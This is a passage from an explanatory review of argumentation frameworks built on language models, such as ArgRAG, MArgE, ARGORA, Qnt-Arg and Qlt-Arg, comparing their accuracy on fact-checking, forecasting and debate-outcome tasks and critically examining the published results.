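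Some systems use several ratings for each argument. In ARGORA, Jin and colleagues average separate ratings for relevance to the task, supporting evidence and logical soundness to get the base score. A reader can then see whether a low score reflects weak evidence or poor logic. They also exclude scores of exactly 0 and 1 to avoid the problems with extreme base scores described earlier.

The scores can also come from a person instead of a model. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* converts a person's ranking of the arguments into base scores. This suits decisions that depend on what someone values, such as choosing between two treatments with different side effects. It is less suitable for checking facts, since a user's preference for an argument does not make it true.

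## Does it help to take the arguments from documents or from several models?

An ArgLLM's arguments come only from what one model learned in training, so if the model never learned the decisive fact, neither the supporting nor the attacking arguments will contain it. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2025) give this as their reason for combining arguments from several sources in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*. Documents can supply facts that the model lacks, and a second model may have learned facts that the first did not.

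New sources also bring new conflicts, and the system needs a rule for settling them. *Contradiction to Consensus* (Biswas and Uzuner, 2026) notes that most automated fact-checkers rely on a single source of knowledge and ignore disagreements between sources. Adding models doesn't guarantee independent content. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2026) found that when several agents forecast events from identical evidence, they follow one another and do little better than a single agent.

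### Retrieved passages as arguments

The usual way to give a model outside information is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. A program searches a collection for relevant passages and adds them to the model's prompt. The model then answers, but a reader cannot see how it weighed the passages. Zhu, Potyka and colleagues (2025), in *ArgRAG*, turn the passages into a graph instead:

1. A search program finds the five or ten passages closest to the claim. Each becomes an argument with a base score of 0.5, and so does the claim.
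2. A language model labels each passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant. The system deletes the irrelevant ones.
3. The model reads the remaining passages together and lists the pairs that support or contradict each other. These edges run in both directions.
4. The continuous version of quadratic energy calculates the strengths, and the claim counts as true at 0.5 or above.

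If no relevant passage remains, the model answers directly.

In one published example, passages 1 and 2 support a claim and passage 3 attacks it. The published strengths fit a graph in which passages 1 and 2 also support each other, while passages 1 and 3 attack each other. Under the quadratic energy model, the passages have final strengths of about 0.52, 0.61 and 0.39, and the claim has a strength of 0.68. Without the edges between passages, the claim's strength would be only 0.60.

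These extra edges raise the scores of passages that agree, whether or not the passages are independent. If three passages all support one another, each one's score rises from 0.5 to about 0.88, even if two are copies of the third. This could be a problem on the web, where the same rumour often appears in many places.

Zhu and colleagues tested ArgRAG on two datasets. PubHealth has claims about public health, with passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. RAGuard has claims by US presidential candidates, with passages from Reddit discussions, many of them misleading. One baseline answered without passages. The other four used RAG: a standard version, one with an instruction to ignore irrelevant passages, one that also wrote an explanation and a trust score, and one that added chain-of-thought. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the best RAG baseline for each model and ArgRAG with ten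 passages.

| Dataset and model | No passages | Best RAG baseline | ArgRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubHealth, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 75.6 | 83.8 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4o mini | 84.0 | 75.4 | 85.5 |
| PubHealth, GPT-4.1 mini | 83.8 | 67.0 | 89.8 |
| RAGuard, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.8 | 69.7 | 80.4 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4o mini | 77.1 | 75.5 | 81.3 |
| RAGuard, GPT-4.1 mini | 72.5 | 73.7 | 80.4 |

ArgRAG beat the best RAG baseline by 6 to 23 percentage points, but it beat direct answering, which uses no passages, by only 1 to 8 points. Ordinary RAG did worse than direct answering in five of the six rows, so much of ArgRAG's advantage over it comes from avoiding the harm that bad passages do.

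The graph may not be the only reason for this result. ArgRAG discards irrelevant passages before it calculates anything, and falls back to a direct answer if none are left. The RAG baselines have no such fallback, and the accuracy figures combine the claims that used it with those that went through the graph. A useful control would apply the same filter and fallback, then have the model answer from the remaining passages.

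Further tests by Zhu and colleagues give some evidence that the graph itself helps. Removing the edges between passages lowered accuracy, particularly on RAGuard, although even the reduced graph was more accurate than a direct answer. Removing them also made the results less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, probably because the model had fewer relations to label. Using the search program's relevance scores as base scores gave worse results throughout than using 0.5, and the choice of gradual semantics made little difference. But when Han and colleagues retested ArgRAG on other datasets in 2026, they found it less accurate than ordinary RAG (see the next section).

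### Deciding which sources to believe

Equal base scores make an anonymous post count as much as a careful study. In the three-passage example, a reader who trusts passage 3 far more than passage 1 could set their base scores to 0.9 and 0.1, which would lower the claim's strength to 0.46 and reverse the verdict. The fact-checking method ArgCheck (Chen, Lv and colleagues, 2026) instead builds trust into the framework. According to Han and colleagues, it uses priorities between sources and grounded semantics to select the evidence that guides the language model's verdict.

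Grounded semantics first accepts every argument that has no attackers. It then rejects everything those arguments attack, accepts any argument whose attackers have all been rejected, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. If two arguments attack each other and have no other attackers, as in Dung's Nixon example, it accepts neither. Priorities can decide between them.

Qlt-Arg, a related method by Han and colleagues, uses a model to give each passage a credibility score. When two passages contradict each other, only the more credible one attacks the other. In one example, the question was whether a very spicy pepper burned a hole through a man's oesophagus. A news headline described a burn, but the body of the same report attributed the tear to vomiting. The body scored 0.62 and the headline 0.40, so the body attacked the headline, and grounded semantics rejected the headline. The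 final model then correctly answered "no", whereas ordinary RAG had answered "yes".

Under this rule, unlike in a QBAF, several less credible sources cannot together outweigh a more credible one. In Qlt-Arg, a passage with a credibility of 0.62 defeats ten contradicting passages at 0.61, provided nothing more credible attacks it. This protects against repeated rumours, but it makes the result depend on tiny differences in credibility. If two contradicting passages have the same score, neither attacks the other and the system may accept both.

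Han and colleagues' results for Qlt-Arg suggest that this kind of selection often excludes no passages, although they did not test ArgCheck itself. With ten passages per claim, grounded semantics accepted every passage for 73% of the claims in CONFACT, 82% in AVeriTeC and 93.5% in DeepFact-Bench. On CONFACT, the final model was 78.2% accurate with the passages alone. Adding only the list of accepted passages reduced this to 76.7%, while adding both the list and the credibility scores raised it to 80.3%.

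### Merging arguments from different models

*MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) takes its arguments from several models instead of documents. Three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 Mini) each write up to three arguments about a claim and choose whether each one supports or opposes it. A second layer adds up to three replies to each argument. The system then joins the three models' argument trees at the claim. GPT-4o mini, a stronger model, rates every argument for relevance, factuality and ambiguity, and DF-QuAD calculates the verdict.

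The tests used the same three datasets as the original ArgLLM experiment. Each claim's starting score was either 0.5 or GPT-4o mini's rating of its truth. The table shows accuracy in per cent for one layer of arguments.

| Method | TruthfulClaim | StrategyClaim | MedClaim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single small model | 71.0 | 65.2 | 60.2 |
| Vote of the three small models | 72.4 | 64.2 | 57.0 |
| Vote of three separate graphs, neutral start | 68.3 | 66.1 | 56.8 |
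| MArgE, neutral start | 71.5 | 69.5 | 58.0 |
| GPT-4o mini alone | 80.2 | 79.4 | 76.0 |
| Vote of three separate graphs, estimated start | 82.3 | 78.2 | 68.2 |
| MArgE, estimated start | 83.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |

The most direct comparison is between MArgE and a vote of separate graphs, because both use the same methods to write and score arguments. MArgE was 1 to 6 points more accurate on all three datasets, at both depths and with both starting scores, so merging the arguments worked better than merging the verdicts.

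However, MArgE does not clearly improve on GPT-4o mini. With a neutral start, it was 9 to 18 points less accurate than asking GPT-4o mini directly, even though GPT-4o mini scored all its arguments. Letting GPT-4o mini rate the claim as well (an estimated start) added about 13 points on average. MArgE then beat GPT-4o mini on two datasets and lost on the third, with almost the same average (78.3% against 78.5%). A second layer raised MArgE's average to 79.1%. As with the single-model ArgLLMs, most of the accuracy seems to come from the direct estimate. The main comparison lacks the obvious control, GPT-4o mini's rating of the claim without any arguments.

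Ng and colleagues also tried merging arguments with similar meanings. This never improved accuracy and lowered it by 0.8 points on average, so in these small trees near-duplicate arguments were either rare or fairly harmless.

Another alternative is a debate in which one small model defends the correct answer, another opposes it and GPT-4o mini judges the transcript. Accuracy depended heavily on which model took which role. With Llama and Phi on TruthfulClaim, it ranged from 59.4% to 84.2% and was highest when Llama defended the correct answer. A user could not choose that arrangement without already knowing the correct answer. MArgE reached about 82% with the same two models, but GPT-4o mini had to read about eight times as much text as in a debate, mostly because it scored each argument in a separate request.

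### Forecasting with news articles

Forecasting is a good test of whether outside information helps, because a model cannot have learned the outcome of an event that happened after its training. Gorur and colleagues turned questions from two forecasting websites into claims, 2,923 from Good Judgment Open and 388 from Metaculus. One type of agent was an ordinary ArgLLM. Another read summaries of five articles from the *New York Times* or the *Guardian* before writing its arguments. A third used the summaries themselves as arguments, much as ArgRAG does.

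The table shows accuracy in per cent with one layer of arguments, averaged over six models.

| Material for the arguments | Good Judgment Open, neutral start | Good Judgment Open, estimated start | Metaculus, neutral start | Metaculus, estimated start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own knowledge | 72.7 | 69.8 | 72.2 | 70.3 |
| *New York Times* | 70.5 | 65.8 | 78.5 | 76.7 |
| *Guardian* | 71.2 | 71.5 | 77.8 | 75.3 |

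Articles raised accuracy by 5 to 6 points on Metaculus but lowered it in three of the four comparisons on Good Judgment Open, so the paper's conclusion that agents with articles "consistently outperformed" those without is too strong. Part of the Metaculus gain may also come from timing, because the system could use any article published before a question closed, and an article from the final week may almost reveal the answer.

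Starting from a neutral value worked better than starting from the model's estimate in five of the six combinations of row and dataset, whereas the estimate tended to work better for factual claims. A model's first guess is probably less useful when the question is about the future.

The agent that used the summaries directly as arguments scored between 29% and 49% on Good Judgment Open. Gorur and colleagues explain that news summaries rarely contain arguments, so they received very low base scores. On Metaculus, the same agent scored between 63% and 79%.

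To combine the agents' arguments, the system groups those that have similar meanings and take the same side on the same point, then gives each group the average or maximum of its members' base scores. In one example, one agent scores an objection at 0.2, while another scores a similar objection at 0.7 and backs it with two arguments. Each agent also gives one argument supporting the claim, scored at 0.8 and 0.4 respectively. Under DF-QuAD with a neutral start, the claim's strength is 0.66 with averaging, 0.55 with the maximum, and 0.52 if the arguments are left separate. Averaging can therefore let one agent's low rating weaken another's strong objection.

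Pairing models raised accuracy in some cases and lowered it in others. On Good Judgment Open with an estimated start, Llama 3 scored 75% alone and Gemma 57%, and the system scored 78% when it combined them by the maximum rule. On Metaculus with a neutral start, Llama 3 scored 81% alone but only 66% with Mixtral, 61% with Mistral and 68% with Gemma 2. Each of these paired scores is exactly what the partner scored alone, which would be a strange coincidence and may point to an error in the calculation or the table.

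Gorur and colleagues report the most significant gains when agents used different outside sources, which is consistent with the herding that Li and colleagues describe. Combinations of three agents (one without articles and one for each newspaper) did not always beat the best of the three. The comparison does not include a model that read the same articles and answered directly, so it cannot show whether the graphs helped. Gorur and colleagues also do not report the accuracy of always predicting "no", which could be high if most of the claims made from the multiple-choice options were false.

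### When a judge can override the graph

The experts in ARGORA, by Jin and colleagues, are usually copies of one model, so any diversity comes from their discussion rather than from different training or documents. Each expert proposes an answer to a question, and then they write arguments for and against the proposals. Each answer is the root of its own tree of arguments. A coordinating model assigns the base scores, DF-QuAD calculates the strengths, and ARGORA selects the strongest answer.

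The coordinating model then acts as a judge. It receives the answers and a shortened transcript, but not the graph or its scores, and assigns a confidence score to each answer. If its top answer differs from the graph's, the system compares the two answers' shares of the total confidence and the total strength. The judge's answer can override the graph's only if it leads by a set margin.

Suppose answer A has a strength of 0.6 and answer B has 0.5, so A's share of the total is 0.55. The judge gives A 0.2 and B 0.8. The system looks for a single edge whose removal would make B the winner. If A has a base score of 0.5, a supporter at 0.4 and an attacker at 0.2, removing the support edge lowers A's strength to 0.4, and B wins. The system removes the edge only if the benefit of moving the graph closer to the judge's scores outweighs a penalty for changing the strengths.

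Jin and colleagues tested three experts, all copies of GPT-4o mini, on seven sets of questions. The baselines were direct answers and chain-of-thought answers, each taken from one run or from a vote of three. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Test | Questions | Best baseline | Graph alone | With override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 500 | 61.8 | 63.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medicine) | 500 | 82.2 | 81.2 | 81.6 |
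| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 500 | 82.6 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 198 | 45.9 | 45.0 | 45.5 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2 | 66.4 | 66.4 |
| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3 | 52.3 | 52.3 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8 | 56.4 | 56.4 |

The graph alone beat the best baseline on four tests, tied on one and lost on two. It also made more model requests than a vote of three, because the experts had to generate arguments and the coordinating model had to score them. A more direct check of the DF-QuAD formula is to compare the graph's winner with the answer that had the highest base score before the formula ran. When the experts disagreed, the formula corrected more errors than it introduced on six of the seven tests, all except object placement.

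The override gained two correct answers on MedQA and one on GPQA Diamond, and lost one on MMLU-Pro, for a net gain of two answers out of 2,454, or less than 0.1 percentage points. It must have changed at least four answers, but the exact number can't be calculated from the accuracies, because corrections and new errors can cancel out and one wrong answer can replace another. The largest gain, five answers on object placement, came with a different gradual semantics. Jin and colleagues chose that semantics using the correct answers, so a real user could not count on the same gain.

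The graph fully determines the choice between the proposed answers unless the override acts. If it does, ARGORA deletes an edge so that the graph's result matches the judge's, and records the change in its report. The final answer is still calculated from the altered graph, but the deletion reflects the preference of the judge, which is a black-box model, and not a fault found in the argument. Since the override affects accuracy so little, a designer could keep the graph's answer and show the judge's disagreement as a warning, so that a person can look at the arguments again.

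## On which tasks does argumentation beat a direct answer?

The experiments described so far used different models and test sets, so they can't show which kinds of decision suit an argumentation framework. In November 2026, Han and colleagues compared several designs on six sets of debates and three sets of claims for fact-checking, using mainly one language model. ArgLLM and ArgRAG both did worse than asking that model directly. Qnt-Arg, the researchers' own design for debates, was 1.4 percentage points more accurate than the best method without arguments. A version of Qlt-Arg, their design for fact-checking, beat ordinary retrieval by one to six claims per test.

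### Six kinds of debate

Each test case contains a debate, the rule for deciding its outcome, and a true or false claim about that outcome. Han and colleagues removed any text that announced the result.

- **CMV** (498 cases) comes from the online forum Change My View. The claim is that a particular chain of replies changed the original poster's mind.
- **DebateArt** (94 cases) has online debates, and the claim is that the "pro" side won.
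- **CEDAR** (489 cases) has debates in Chinese, and the claim is that the affirmative side won.
- **IQ2** (105 cases) has formal debates in front of an audience. The claim is that the side arguing for the motion gained more support.
- **Supreme Court** (500 cases) asks whether the petitioner, the party that brought the case to the court, won.
- **Wikipedia** (500 cases) uses 250 discussions about whether to keep, delete, merge or redirect an article. Each discussion provides one true claim and one false one.

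The language model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Han and colleagues also used decision models, a recent type of model that writes no text. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes a decision model called Jev, to which the user gives material and a question with a fixed form of answer. If the question is whether a statement is true, Jev returns a number from 0 to 1. A decision model is at least as much of a black box as a language model because it gives no reasons. The debate tests used a different decision model, Perplexity Decider.

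The table shows accuracy in per cent, to one decimal place for the individual datasets. The vote of five is the majority answer among five answers from DeepSeek.

| Method | CMV | DebateArt | CEDAR | IQ2 | Supreme Court | Wikipedia | All 2,186 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 68.5 | 70.2 | 58.3 | 59.0 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 74.38 |
| Decision model | 70.3 | 77.7 | 66.5 | 60.0 | 76.6 | 97.8 | 76.99 |
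| Chain-of-thought | 69.3 | 70.2 | 58.1 | 59.0 | 81.6 | 97.6 | 75.62 |
| Vote of five | 69.1 | 74.5 | 60.1 | 56.2 | 83.6 | 97.2 | 76.44 |
| ArgLLM, one layer | 62.0 | 61.7 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 64.6 | 87.4 | 65.69 |
| ArgLLM, two layers | 61.2 | 63.8 | 51.7 | 48.6 | 65.2 | 83.6 | 64.64 |
| Qnt-Arg, one layer | 72.3 | 77.7 | 66.9 | 59.0 | 80.2 | 97.8 | 78.32 |
| Qnt-Arg, two layers | 70.9 | 76.6 | 67.9 | 60.0 | 81.0 | 97.8 | 78.41 |

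ArgLLM was less accurate than a direct answer on every dataset, by 9 to 10 points overall. On the Wikipedia discussions, where a direct answer is almost always right, it was 10 points less accurate with one layer of arguments and 14 points less accurate with two.

The retest used ArgLLM with a neutral starting score, which was the less accurate version in the earlier tests. Qnt-Arg had an estimated starting score, so the gap of almost 14 points between them is not a fair measure of the two designs.

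### Building arguments from the speakers

An ArgLLM writes one argument for the claim and one against it, however lopsided the debate was. Qnt-Arg builds its graph around the people who took part:

1. The system creates one agent for each selected speaker. All the agents are copies of the same language model. Each reads the whole debate and also gets its own speaker's statements in order.
2. Each agent writes one argument about the outcome and declares whether it supports or attacks the claim.
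3. For a second layer, each agent writes one supporting and one attacking argument, and chooses which of the existing arguments each one should address.
4. The language model gives every argument separate scores for its validity (the base score) and its relation to its target (the edge weight).
5. The decision model's score for the claim becomes the starting score. DF-QuAD with edge weights then calculates the claim's strength.

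If most speakers' agents predict that the petitioner will win, the graph has more supporters than attackers. An ArgLLM's graph cannot show such a majority. The graph grows with the number of speakers. Eight speakers produce 8 arguments with one layer and 24 with two, but the second layer added only two correct decisions out of 2,186.

In one published example, the motion was that competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs. The side for the motion won over more of the audience, but the decision model gave that outcome a score of only 0.385. The first-layer arguments favoured the correct outcome, but not by enough to make the verdict "true". Two second-layer arguments then attacked the arguments against the claim, on the grounds that emotional anecdotes might not convert undecided voters. These two rebuttals raised the claim's strength from 0.492 to 0.526, which changed the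 verdict from "false" to "true".

Working backwards through DF-QuAD gives an aggregate of about 0.17 without the rebuttals and 0.23 with them. The claim needed 0.19 to reach the threshold, so it passed only with the rebuttals. They mattered because the decision model had given the claim such a low starting score. From a neutral start, it would have passed without them.

An agent can add reasons from the language model's own knowledge, so the graph may show an argument under the name of a speaker who never made it.

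### What each part contributes

Han and colleagues removed parts of Qnt-Arg in turn while keeping two layers of arguments. The table sets these results beside two simpler methods.

| What produces the verdict | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Count of the speaker agents' positions | 71.82 |
| Formula, neutral start, one score per argument | 72.37 |
| Formula, neutral start, separate scores | 74.75 |
| Formula, decision model's start, one score per argument | 76.72 |
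| Decision model alone | 76.99 |
| Formula, decision model's start, separate scores | 78.41 |

Starting at a neutral 0.5 lowered accuracy by 3.66 points, merging each argument's two scores into one lowered it by 1.69, and making both changes lowered it by 6.04. The version with both changes is the closest match to ArgLLM, which also starts at 0.5 and gives each argument a single score, but it was still 7.7 points more accurate than ArgLLM. This is probably because its arguments come from the speakers, although debates with more than two speakers also give it more arguments than ArgLLM can have.

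The formula explains little of that gap. Just counting how many agents supported or attacked the claim gave 71.82%, 6 to 7 points above ArgLLM. Adding a second layer, scoring each argument once and running DF-QuAD together improved on the count by only about 12 cases.

Giving each argument separate scores matters more: with a single score per argument, the graph made the decision model slightly less accurate than it was alone. This may be because a debater can make a sound point that has little to do with who wins, and a single score represents such points poorly.

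In the version with a neutral start and separate scores, the whole verdict follows from written arguments and their scores. This version was right in 74.75% of cases, against 74.38% for a direct answer. In the original ArgLLM tests, by contrast, a neutral start lowered accuracy by about six points. On debates, a fully traceable verdict can therefore be as accurate as a direct answer from the same model, although chain-of-thought and the vote of five were both somewhat more accurate than either.

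Accuracy also depends on which model does each job. When DeepSeek supplied both the starting score and the argument scores, Qnt-Arg reached 75.30%, getting about 20 more cases right than DeepSeek's direct answer but fewer than the vote of five. When the decision model supplied every score, accuracy was 76.53%, slightly lower than that model achieved alone. The best version combines two models. As a control, Han and colleagues averaged the two models' direct scores without any arguments. They report that accuracy was below 78.41% but don't give the figure.

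### Does the formula do better than a model judging the same graph?

Han and colleagues compared a formula with a language model for making the final decision from the same arguments. With two layers, the formula was right 78.41% of the time. DeepSeek scored 75.07% when given the complete graph, including all the scores, and 73.92% when given only the texts of the arguments.

With the complete graph, DeepSeek also received the decision model's starting score. It would have scored 76.99% by copying that score's verdict every time, but it did worse. The formula combined the same numbers more effectively.

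The text-only result is harder to interpret because DeepSeek did not receive the starting score in that test. The formula with a neutral starting score is a closer comparison. It scored 74.75%, less than a percentage point higher than DeepSeek.

Language models can make mistakes when they do the formal reasoning themselves. In *Enhancing Conflict Resolution in Language Models via Abstract Argumentation* (2024), models that had to work out which arguments in a graph were acceptable sometimes cited attacks that did not exist, or labelled an argument correctly and then misinterpreted the label. Those models are now old, but a short program avoids both errors and needs very little computation.

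### Where the extra correct decisions come from

Qnt-Arg helped most when the decision model was unsure, with a score near 0.5. When the model's confidence in either answer was at least 0.8, Qnt-Arg corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. Accuracy in this group fell by 0.63 percentage points, which implies that the group contained about 1,270 cases. Qnt-Arg gained a net 31 correct answers over all cases, so it must have gained 39 among the remaining 900 or so, or about 4 percentage points.

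Some of this difference follows from DF-QuAD, under which arguments rarely overturn a confident starting score. They changed fewer than one in twenty of the confident verdicts, and most of those changes were wrong. Keeping the decision model's verdict whenever its confidence was 0.8 or more would have raised accuracy to about 78.8%, but that cut-off comes from the same cases and would need a test on new ones.

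Qnt-Arg decided 31 more cases correctly than the decision model, 22 of them in the Supreme Court dataset. It scored 81.0% on that dataset, compared with 76.6% for the decision model, but two simpler methods did better still, chain-of-thought with 81.6% and the vote of five with 83.6%. On the other five datasets together, Qnt-Arg led the decision model by nine cases out of 1,686.

The models may also have learned some of these outcomes in training, since Supreme Court rulings are public, even though the results were deleted from the transcripts. This would probably improve direct answers more than answers based on a graph of arguments.

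### Is a lead of 31 cases large enough?

The lead of 1.42 points over the decision model is small, and Han and colleagues report neither error bars nor significance tests. A single accuracy of 77% on 2,186 cases has a margin of error of about 1.8 points. That margin is too wide for comparing two methods on the same cases, because both get many of the same cases wrong. The uncertainty in the lead depends on how many cases the two methods decide differently.

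The figures above imply that Qnt-Arg and the decision model gave different verdicts in at least 97 cases. A net gain of 31 would be unlikely to arise by chance if they differed in around 100 or 150 cases, but would be within the usual range of chance variation if they differed in more than about 250. Han and colleagues used ArgLLM code from Zhou and colleagues, who estimated this kind of uncertainty by resampling their test cases 5,000 times. The same method would work here.

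Statistical significance would not settle the matter, because the researchers compared many versions on the same cases. The decision model also had a fixed threshold of 0.5. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that this default can waste much of the information in a decision model's scores. In their illustration, a model scores every failure at 0.40 and every success at 0.10. A threshold of 0.30 would separate the two, but a threshold of 0.50 detects no failures. Tuning the decision model's threshold on separate debates might close the 31-case gap without any arguments, although Qnt-Arg could benefit from tuning too.

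The lead over DeepSeek's direct answer is much larger, at 88 cases. But the decision model alone accounts for 57 of those.

### Fact-checking with retrieved evidence

For fact-checking, Han and colleagues gave each method the same five or ten retrieved passages. CONFACT has about 610 questions, and AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench have about 200 claims each. Jev was the decision model. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

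| Method | CONFACT, 5 | CONFACT, 10 | AVeriTeC, 5 | AVeriTeC, 10 | DeepFact, 5 | DeepFact, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer, no passages | 78.6 | 78.6 | 68.0 | 68.0 | 84.0 | 84.0 |
| Ordinary RAG | 76.9 | 78.2 | 76.5 | 78.0 | 84.4 | 83.0 |
| Decision model with passages | 75.9 | 76.3 | 79.5 | 80.0 | 86.5 | 86.0 |
| ArgRAG | 68.7 | 68.7 | 63.5 | 62.3 | 81.0 | 79.5 |
| ArgRAG with edge weights | 68.7 | 69.2 | 69.0 | 68.8 | 83.0 | 81.0 |
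| Qnt-Arg | 70.4 | 69.5 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 86.0 | 84.0 |
| Qlt-Arg on every claim | 79.1 | 80.3 | 75.9 | 77.9 | 81.0 | 82.0 |
| Qlt-Arg with filter | 77.1 | 78.4 | 78.0 | 80.5 | 87.5 | 84.0 |

ArgRAG was less accurate than ordinary RAG in all six settings, by 3 to 16 points. It was also less accurate than a direct answer without any passages. This contradicts the original tests, in which ArgRAG beat both. Han and colleagues also tried replacing ArgRAG's uniform base scores with a model's estimates and adding edge weights. These changes helped on AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench, but never enough to match ordinary RAG.

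One probable reason is that the passages hurt accuracy less here than in the original tests. They raised DeepSeek's accuracy on AVeriTeC by about ten points and made little difference on the other two datasets. A graph therefore had less harm to prevent and could lose more useful detail by reducing each passage to a few numbers.

### Grounded semantics and Qlt-Arg

The grounded semantics in Qlt-Arg, which the previous section described in words, has a short formal definition. A set of arguments S defends an argument if S attacks every one of its attackers. Let Γ(S) be the set of all arguments that S defends. The calculation starts with the empty set and repeats one step:

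- E₀ = ∅
- Eₖ₊₁ = Γ(Eₖ), until the set stops changing

The result is the grounded extension, the smallest set that contains exactly the arguments it defends. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026), which uses the same semantics for scientific claims, notes that the calculation takes at most as many steps as there are arguments.

Suppose passage A has a credibility of 0.9, B has 0.7 and C has 0.5. A contradicts B, and B contradicts C. In Qlt-Arg, the more credible passage in each pair attacks the other, so A attacks B and B attacks C. Nothing attacks A, so E₁ = {A}. A attacks C's only attacker, so E₂ = {A, C}, and the next step changes nothing. The semantics accepts C, the least credible passage, and rejects B, so a passage's credibility alone does not determine whether it is accepted.

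Qlt-Arg never leaves a passage undecided, because attacks always run from higher to lower credibility and so cannot form a cycle.

DeepSeek still gives the final answer, so a reader can recalculate the list of accepted passages but cannot check whether or how DeepSeek used it. The explanation is therefore weaker than Qnt-Arg's, where the formula produces the verdict.

The list alone lowered accuracy on CONFACT, which suggests that DeepSeek does not simply follow it. The credibility scores alone hardly helped (78.5% accuracy), so the improvement required both the list and the scores.

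### How often did the graph change anything?

The semantics accepted every passage for 73% to 93.5% of claims, so the list usually did not help DeepSeek distinguish between passages. Han and colleagues therefore added a filter that uses Qlt-Arg when the semantics rejects at least one passage and ordinary RAG otherwise. They designed the filter after examining results on these datasets, so its measured performance may be somewhat inflated.

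The filter also lets us work out where Qlt-Arg's gains come from, because the filtered version differs from ordinary RAG only on claims with a rejected passage. The table gives approximate claim counts, calculated from the published percentages for ten passages.

| Dataset | Claims with a rejected passage | Net gain over RAG on these claims | Net gain from using Qlt-Arg on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
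| CONFACT | 164 of 610 | +1 | +12 |
| AVeriTeC | 36 of 200 | +5 | −5 |
| DeepFact-Bench | 13 of 200 | +2 | −4 |

On CONFACT, almost all of the improvement came from questions on which the grounded semantics rejected nothing, so the semantics cannot have caused that improvement. The credibility scores or the different prompt may have helped.

Han and colleagues interpret CONFACT more favourably. They found that Qlt-Arg led the decision model by 8.54 points when the semantics rejected a passage and by only 2.47 when it did not. But this comparison changes both the method and the model that gives the final answer. Ordinary RAG, which uses the same final model as Qlt-Arg, answered nearly as many of the 164 questions correctly.

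On AVeriTeC and DeepFact-Bench, the graph seems to help when it rejects something, but the evidence is a net gain of only seven claims. At its best, the filtered version scored 80.5% and 87.5% on these datasets, getting one and two more claims right than the decision model did with the same passages. An accuracy of 80% on 200 claims has a margin of error of about 5.5 points.

### Conditions that favour argumentation

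Argumentation seems to need real disagreement in the input to beat a direct answer, because it works by resolving conflicts. Whether the method suits the kind of disagreement also matters. Qnt-Arg was 2 to 9 points less accurate than ordinary RAG on CONFACT and AVeriTeC, though slightly better on DeepFact-Bench. Qlt-Arg reached about 75.4% on the debates, three points below Qnt-Arg. A formula that adds up support suits debates, where many speakers' reasons can each add some weight, but it handles conflicting documents poorly, because one reliable correction may need to outweigh several repetitions of an error.

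For argumentation to help, the model must also be unsure without the arguments. The Wikipedia discussions contain plenty of disagreement, but the decision model already gets 97.8% of the outcomes right, and Qnt-Arg gets the same score. A system could use its starting score to decide which cases are worth building a graph for.

Arguments seem to work better when they come from different speakers or sources than when one model generates them for each side. Results from the multi-model system by Ng and colleagues also suggest this, since merging several models' arguments worked better than voting on their separate graphs.

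These conditions do not guarantee an improvement. The IQ2 debates contain real disagreement and arguments from named speakers, and the decision model is unsure about them, but Qnt-Arg and the decision model both scored 60.0%. How audience members change their minds may depend on things a transcript barely records, such as delivery or who attended. With only 105 debates, the comparison could also have missed a difference of several points in either direction.

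### Stronger models and longer reasoning

DeepSeek-V4-Flash ran in non-thinking mode, without the extended reasoning it can produce before an answer. It is also the smaller model in its family, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that it is significantly weaker in general knowledge than the larger one. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) describes how a larger thinking budget can bring Flash's reasoning close to the larger model's.

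The model that Han and colleagues used already had a stronger successor when their study appeared. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a success rate of 74.2% for the successor on a software engineering test, compared with 54.4% for the earlier model. Decision models were also improving. Husain and Saha tested six, including Perplexity Decider, on finding errors in 100 records of a leasing agent's work. OpenAI's model was the best at separating good records from bad ones.

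The chain-of-thought baseline gives only a rough idea of how extended reasoning would affect accuracy. It raised accuracy by 4.6 points on the Supreme Court cases but by 1.2 overall. A model with more time to reason might weigh the speakers' arguments well enough to make the graph unnecessary. It might also write better arguments and score them more reliably, which would help Qnt-Arg. The earlier ArgLLM tests give some reason to expect the first outcome, because the models with the best direct answers lost the most accuracy when a neutral graph replaced those answers. Running both the direct answer and Qnt-Arg with extended reasoning on the same debates would test this.

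## Can training recover the lost accuracy?

The systems described so far use language models without training them to write or score arguments. After GPT-4o proved less accurate with arguments than without them, Freedman and colleagues suggested that training for the task might help. In 2026, they tested this with a method called inference-time argumentation. Training the model that scores the arguments raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy above that of its untrained direct answers, but a second model was still less accurate than its own untrained direct answers. The scorer that did best on one test was also worse than the untrained model at ranking arguments by quality.

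### Training through the formula

Inference-time argumentation uses a writer model to produce the arguments and a scorer model to give them base scores. The claim itself always starts at 0.5, and DF-QuAD then calculates its final strength. The verdict is "false" if that strength is 1/3 or below, "true" if it is 2/3 or above and "uncertain" in between. A claim therefore counts as true only if the combined support exceeds the combined attack by at least 1/3.

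The scorer consists of Qwen3-8B and a small extra network that turns the model's internal representation of a claim and an argument into a number. Freedman and colleagues first trained only the extra network, to reproduce the scores that Qwen3-8B gives when prompted. They then trained the whole scorer on claims labelled true, uncertain or false, which were given target strengths of 1, 0.5 and 0. They set no targets for the arguments' scores. Training reduces the loss, which is the squared difference between the target and the claim's strength. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so a program can calculate how a small change in each base score would change the loss.

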